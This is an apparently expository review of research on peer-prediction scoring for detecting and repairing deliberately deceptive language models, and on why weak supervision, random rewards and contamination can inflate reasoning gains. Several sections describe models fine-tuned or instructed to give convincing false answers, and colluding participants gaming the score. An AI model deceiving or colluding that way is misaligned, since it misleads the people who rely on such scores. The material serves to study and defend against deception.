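The slides use a puzzle in which a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Many people say the small circle rotates 3 times, which is the ratio of the radii. The right answer is 4, and even the people who wrote the question for the 1982 SAT, an American admissions test, got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can probably guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 is unlikely to guess that others will say 4. An observer who can't solve the puzzle could therefore tell who understands it better by comparing how well people predict each other's answers.

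With an ideal expert, the score doesn't use this asymmetry. If the source's answer makes the target's four times as probable, then the target's answer also makes the source's four times as probable, so both earn the same score. Two participants would always tie, and the expert could tell them apart only by how well each predicts a third participant's answer. Real experts are less consistent. In the legal example, the deceptive answer scored −16.4 for predicting one honest answer, which scored 4.2 for predicting the deceptive one. Qiu and colleagues report that the method often works with only two participants, but this must be because real experts depart from the ideal.

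The expert has to detect when one answer makes another more likely, for instance because both use the same formula, but it still doesn't have to identify the right answer. The evidence about what is true comes from the participants, much as it comes from the strong model when a weak model only checks agreement. The expert's task is harder than checking agreement because it has to assign a probability to a long text.

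### Repairing a deceptive model

To test the method as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 false answers, then tried to reverse this with DPO on 120,000 preference pairs. For each question, they collected answers from several participants, some of them instructed to deceive, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a 135-million-parameter model with no special training for the task. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, and they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

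The original model was right 50.8% of the time. The table shows accuracy after three amounts of deceptive training and the best accuracy after repair.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after deception | Best accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2 | 43.2 | 54% |

The repair recovered half to three fifths of the lost accuracy, which Qiu and colleagues describe as most of it. Further training would probably not have recovered the rest, since accuracy had almost stopped rising after 3,200 steps.

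For comparison, they replaced the peer-prediction scores with a model's direct ratings of each answer from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert gave better results than direct ratings by the same model or by Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times as large. Because the scores affected the outcome, DPO on such answers alone can't explain all of the recovery.

The comparison is less even than it looks from the model sizes, because the judge assesses one answer at a time, whereas the peer-prediction score uses everything the other participants wrote. Some of the score's advantage may come from having several answers to compare, and a judge could be given several answers too. The extra predictions also take more compute. With two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, scoring all the questions takes 20–80 GPU hours, compared with 10–30 for a 7-billion-parameter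 judge rating a single model.

### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify deceptive answers without any training. The participants in each test were copies of one model, so they differed only in their instructions. Some had to answer informatively, and others had to give false but extremely convincing answers. A logistic regression predicted from each score whether the participant was honest.

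Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because they found the false answers convincing. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and as more participants were added, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert.

They explain the trend by comparing the expert to a juror who must predict what a defendant will say after hearing an informant. A juror who can work out the case alone gains little from the informant, but a weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more harm. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and false testimony, which makes deception easier to spot.

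Each series of tests used the same participants and changed only the expert, so "a wider gap" means a smaller expert. The result reflects larger experts doing badly as much as smaller ones doing well. This is clearest in a separate test on answers by models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for which the table gives the correlation between score and correctness.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
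|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The 7-billion-parameter judge did better than peer prediction with any expert, so asking such a judge directly is the better way to find out which ordinary answers are right. This is compatible with the training result if the preference pairs contained many falsehoods written to convince, which a direct judge is likely to miss.

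Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations partly to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but this can't explain why the sign changes. The juror comparison doesn't explain it either, because it predicts that a capable expert's scores will become uninformative, not that they will favour wrong answers. A user would have to find a suitable expert by trying several on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, so the method again requires some ground truth.

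Success also varied by model and subject. When one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model answered each question, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the models. Average scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) and physics (0.75), but were almost unrelated to it in the humanities (0.02) and fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge (−0.56).

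Deception may be easier to detect when a model has been told to deceive than when it has learned to. The researchers therefore repeated the test with MisleadLM, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Smaller experts again did better. The repair experiment did not include a model of this kind, because its deceptive model had learned directly from false answers.

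### Shared lies and shared mistakes

Under the first theorem, a participant can't gain by being the only one to lie, but the theorem offers much less protection when several lie together. With four Llama-3.1-8B participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when the participants were evenly divided, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a deceptive participant would on average have scored higher by switching to honest answers.

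The deceptive participants in this test followed the same instruction but didn't coordinate their answers, and real collusion could be harder to resist. In the rating example, if everyone agrees to report "good" while the expert still assumes honest reports, each report raises the expert's forecast from 65% to 71%. Each rater then scores $\ln(0.71/0.65) \approx 0.09$, about six times the average for honest reporting. An expert that has seen a few earlier answers might detect such a simple pattern, but it would probably miss more selective lying. The slides propose larger and more varied groups as a defence, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

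Honest participants can cause the same problem if they share a misconception. Suppose nearly all of them answer 3 to the puzzle about the circles, and the expert gives that answer a probability of 0.7 before seeing a source. A source that also gives 3 might raise this to 0.9 and score 0.25. A source that correctly gives 4 might lower it to 0.5 and score −0.34. Training on these scores would teach the model the common mistake. An expert that had learned how common the mistake is could avoid this by still predicting 3 after reading the right solution, but a weak expert is less likely to have learned that.

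Using participants from different developers should reduce shared errors but not remove them. Qiu and colleagues tested groups containing an honest and a deceptive version each of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, and again found that smaller experts did better. Because there were equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, the method cannot have worked merely by favouring the majority. But the deception was deliberate, so the test doesn't show what happens when honest models make the same mistake.

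### Restoring honesty without adding ability

None of the repaired models exceeded the original model's 50.8%. Qiu and colleagues also report that peer-prediction training had little effect on models that had not been made deceptive, which they take as a sign that the scores suit such models as they are. The experiments therefore give no evidence that the method raises a model's ability. The deceptive model probably still had most of the knowledge it needed, and training made it use that knowledge again.

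The theory supports the same conclusion, since the scoring rewards a model for reporting what it already believes. A model can't raise its score by reporting something that only it knows, because that doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. If a strong model alone has found the flaw in a widely accepted proof, explaining the flaw may not improve its score. This is a serious limitation for supervising models that know more than their supervisors. A larger group makes it less likely that only one participant knows something, but Qiu and colleagues aren't satisfied with this remedy either.

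Their training was also a single round of DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The theorems describe what happens once every participant has adapted to the reward, and one round can't show whether models would reach that point or learn to exploit the expert along the way. For example, a small expert could predict a text better after seeing a source that merely repeats the text's stock phrases. Testing this would require reinforcement learning. The slides list training the source, target and expert together as future work.

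## Where the improvement comes from

Suppose a strong model scores 50% on a test, trains on its own answers with labels from a judge that scores 30%, and then scores 60%. The labels may well have brought out ability the strong model already had. People often infer this because the model couldn't have copied the extra ability from a judge that does worse. But the inference holds only if the judge had no useful information that the strong model lacked, no better source of information was involved, and the ten-point gain reflects a real change in ability.

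A judge that is weaker overall can still answer some questions that the strong model gets wrong. If the two models' successes are unrelated, the judge can solve 30% of those questions, or 15% of the whole test, which is more than enough to account for the ten-point improvement. It may also recognise right answers that it couldn't have produced.

Better information can also reach the strong model through the weak one. Tao and Li's annotator had learned from human labels, and a filter that used ground truth screened the weak critics' comments. In both cases, part of the gain may come from the human labels or the ground truth.

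The model may have gained the ten points without any new problem-solving ability. It may have learned to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it or to finish before it runs out of tokens, or it may have scored higher on the second test by chance. Even if the judge's labels brought out an ability the model already had, other training signals might have done so just as well.

### A gain without a judge

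A model can have a right answer as its favourite and still usually give a wrong one. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling makes the right answer's share

$$\frac{0.3^4}{0.3^4 + 7 \times 0.1^4} = \frac{0.0081}{0.0088} \approx 92\%.$$

This is called *sharpening*. It needs no information about which answer is right, and it makes the model worse on questions where the answer it gives most often is wrong.

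Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, trained models to sharpen their own distribution over whole solutions. The model writes 16 candidate solutions, weights them using probabilities from a frozen copy of itself, and trains on the weighted solutions. This raised accuracy by up to 23.0 points on MATH-500 and 27.3 on GSM8K without a judge or reference answers. GRPO with ground-truth rewards, run from the same starting model for the same number of steps, scored 3.8 points lower on MATH-500, though the difference could be due to chance.

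These results support the idea that strong models have latent ability. They also make it harder to conclude that a weak judge brings out that ability, since a model can improve this much without a judge.

### Rewards unrelated to correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows its gain after 300 steps.

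| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| The majority answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A weak judge could therefore have appeared to improve this model by 20 points even if its verdicts were worthless. But OLMo2-7B gained substantially only with correct rewards, and the spurious ones seldom helped Llama models. On AIME 2025, which was written after the training cutoffs of all these models, the rewards other than ground truth changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

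Part of the improvement came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2%, so a reward that encourages code would help the first model but harm Qwen2.5-7B.

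The starting score can also be too low. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training without the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to this level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the latter is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

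### Why random rewards can help

Random rewards have a J of 0, so the average gradient should be zero. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Typically, rewards stop raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its value when the model sampled the answer, and penalties stop lowering it once it is 20% below that value. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which a probability can't reach, so clipping only cuts off penalties. Random rewards then make the token more probable on balance, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

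Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved when they turned clipping off. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because random updates mostly cancel over many steps, while small updates in a constant direction add up.

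Their own explanation is that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right, random rewards cost the right answers an average of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

in total reward measured against the group's mean, compared with a perfect judge. This loss shrinks as $n$ rises above half of $G$. But it exactly equals the amount a perfect judge would have given them, so on average the right answers get no advantage at all. The calculation explains why random rewards do less damage to strong models but not why they improve them.

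Another possible explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and reached the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set. When Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it steadily, but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

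In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered the trained model's accuracy on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in its middle layers. Training also slightly improved the model's accuracy on LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned something about layout.

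Memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. The study compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to add more mathematics and other selected data. It trained each version 16 times, giving both the same answers and the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The difference must therefore come from the model being trained, not from which answers happened to earn a reward.

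Results varied widely between runs. The later version gained 26.8 points on average when it trained on its own new answers, mainly because four of the eight runs reached 59% or more. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness, but they often report the best of several runs, and choosing that run requires ground truth.

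Gupta and Joshi think the cause is still unresolved because these studies used different prompts, clipping and models. But under all the explanations, a model can improve even when the judge contributes nothing.

### Weak supervision across model families

If a judge's labels matter less than the model that learns from them, the same weak supervision should help some models and fail with others. Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They used GRPO with three kinds of weak supervision: very few problems, wrong answer keys, and rewards that the model generated itself. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so even the experiments without ground-truth rewards used ground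 truth to choose the problems.

With only eight problems, every model improved, but by very different amounts. The table shows when the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum, which Rahman and colleagues call saturation, and how much a test score had risen by then.

| Subject and test | Model | Steps to saturation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
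| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 |
| Graphs, Largest Island | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 19.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 1.8 |

The Llama models quickly learned to solve the eight training problems but improved little beyond that. Models that took longer to learn the training problems generally gained more, though not always. On another graph puzzle, Llama gained 10.1 points and Qwen 8.3.

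Some of Qwen's gains probably had little to do with the training problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles raised its MATH-500 score by 21.0 points, which Rahman and colleagues describe as transfer between subjects. Shao and colleagues got almost the same gain from the same model when they used coin flips to decide the rewards.

To test the effect of wrong answer keys, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answer to some problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, most models did about as well as with correct ones. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Qwen on graphs, and Llama on mathematics and science, did worse from 50% onwards. Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same however many keys were wrong, so it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right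 ones.

Learning with 70% of the keys wrong doesn't contradict the threshold at J = 0. A correct key has a J of 1. A wrong key rejects every right answer but accepts only one of the possible wrong ones. If that one makes up a share $f$ of the wrong answers, J on the question is $-f$, and the average over all questions is

$$0.3 - 0.7f,$$

which is positive as long as $f$ is below 43%. With half of the keys wrong, the average is $0.5(1-f)$, which is never negative. J alone therefore doesn't explain why Llama failed there.

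Rewards that the models generated themselves were the least reliable. Rewarding confidence made every model collapse. Majority voting led to lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

Rahman and colleagues suspected that the failing models produced too little variety to learn from, but Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's. *Faithfulness*, whether the written reasoning supports the final answer, was the better predictor. A language model judged this for each solution. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came after reasoning that didn't justify them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. In science, nearly all models' reasoning was faithful, and the variety of their faithful solutions distinguished the models. The evidence covers only a few combinations of model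 and subject, so faithfulness is a plausible predictor but not an established one.

The researchers then tried to repair the failing model, starting from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. One treatment continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. Another fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning or only the final solutions. With both extra pretraining and full reasoning, the model improved when trained with only eight problems, with 70% of the answer keys wrong, or with majority voting. Full reasoning without extra pretraining gave modest gains with eight problems and with majority voting, but none with wrong answer keys. Fine-tuning on final solutions mostly failed, even after the extra pretraining.

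This is good evidence that the outcome depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand. Similarly, Yao and colleagues show that in their theoretical model, a student without pretraining learns almost nothing even from ground truth. But the repair used strong supervision, because Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer. An ability that weak labels later bring out may therefore have been learned earlier from 43,500 checked solutions.

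### Comparison with a model that did not train

Researchers need to confirm that a gain is real before asking what caused it. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B as on their trained models. Any change in the untrained copy's results had to be a measurement error.

Xu and colleagues first tested the model twice on 200 MATH-500 problems, each time taking the model's most probable answer. Between the two runs, it appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. Most of these changes arose because the server processed many requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. When they sent one request at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4.

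Sampling each problem many times reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Some researchers count a problem as newly learned if the model failed every attempt before training and solved it at least once afterwards. With 128 attempts each time, the untrained copy met this criterion on 7 of 25 AIME problems. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts ($0.99^{128} \approx 0.28$), and then a 72% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128.

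Requiring two successes removed all seven false discoveries, but over 110 comparisons between tests of the untrained model, this stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as learned. Xu and colleagues instead pooled eleven tests, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested statistically whether each problem's success rate had risen. This method produced no false gains when they held out each of the eleven tests in turn.

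They used it to compare several kinds of training, each with three rounds on problems from the same source. The table shows results on 60 recent AIME problems, including the 22 that the untrained model had solved at most 5 times in 1,408 attempts. Where there are three numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Who wrote the solutions | What selected or rewarded them | Change in accuracy | Rarely solved problems improved |
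|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ground truth | +1.8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Majority vote, reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model | Ground truth | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

For the rarely solved problems, filtering the model's own solutions by ground truth helped little more than filtering them by vote. Solutions from a stronger model helped far more. The second and fourth rows use the same filter and differ in who wrote the solutions, although Xu and colleagues describe the experiment as varying only the filter. Weak judges, too, can only select from what the strong model writes. If a model solves a problem 5 times in 1,408 attempts, a set of eight answers contains a correct one only 3% of the time, so even a perfect judge usually has no correct answer to accept.

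The result doesn't show that self-training can never add new abilities. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the difference between the stronger model's solutions and majority voting was too small to rule out chance. The training was also short, used one model and adjusted relatively few parameters.

Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some problems falls. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, self-training with ground truth raised accuracy by 5.6 points, yet 106 problems went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved, compared with a typical 8 for the untrained copy. Answer length can also distort the results. Models trained on the stronger model's solutions copied its long-winded style, and in one test the share of their answers that ran out of tokens rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. If Xu and colleagues hadn't checked for this, they would have concluded that the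 most effective training did the most damage.

### The controls a study needs

To find out what a weak judge contributed, a researcher can repeat the training with the same prompts, answers and number of steps, changing only the labels. Let $S_0$ be the starting score, and let the other scores come from training on random labels, on the strong model's own verdicts and on the weak judge's verdicts. The gain then splits into three parts:

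$$S_{\text{weak}} - S_0 = (S_{\text{random}} - S_0) + (S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{random}}) + (S_{\text{weak}} - S_{\text{self}}).$$

If the scores are 50, 54, 58 and 60, 4 points of the 10-point gain come from training on any labels at all. Another 4 come from selection that the strong model could have done alone, and only 2 depend on the weak judge. Each score should be an average over several runs, and an untrained copy should be tested repeatedly to measure how much $S_0$ varies by chance.

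| Labels to compare with the weak judge's | What a clear difference rules out |
|---|---|
| Random labels | The gain came only from training on the answers, whatever their labels |
| The strong model's own verdicts | The strong model could have judged its answers equally well |
| A stronger judge's verdicts | The weak judge's errors made no difference |
| Ground truth | The weak judge was already as good as an answer key |
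| Labels from an annotator that never saw human labels | The human labels behind the annotator made no difference |

How to randomise depends on what the researcher wants to test. Shuffling the judge's verdicts among answers to the same question keeps the number accepted for each question, so the comparison shows whether the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. Shuffling verdicts across all questions also removes any benefit from picking easy questions. Neither method rules out that the judge merely prefers a certain length or format. Testing for that requires labels from a simple rule that favours the same feature, such as "accept the shorter answer".

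The strong model should judge under the same conditions as the weak one. If the weak judge was specially trained and the strong model is only prompted, the comparison measures the effect of the training as well as the difference between the models. Training on ground-truth labels helps to explain failures, because if even correct labels bring no improvement, a better judge won't help, and the problem lies in the questions, the training method or the strong model.

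If the weak annotator learned from human labels, a study also needs a comparison in which the strong model trains directly on those labels. If this works equally well, the weak model added nothing to the human labels.

The Python experiments of Plesner and colleagues show why comparisons with random labels matter. Qwen3-8B seemed to gain a great deal from the 4-billion-parameter judge, but its peak score was between those of the two experiments in which the verdicts carried no information, so the gain is little evidence that the judge's verdicts helped.
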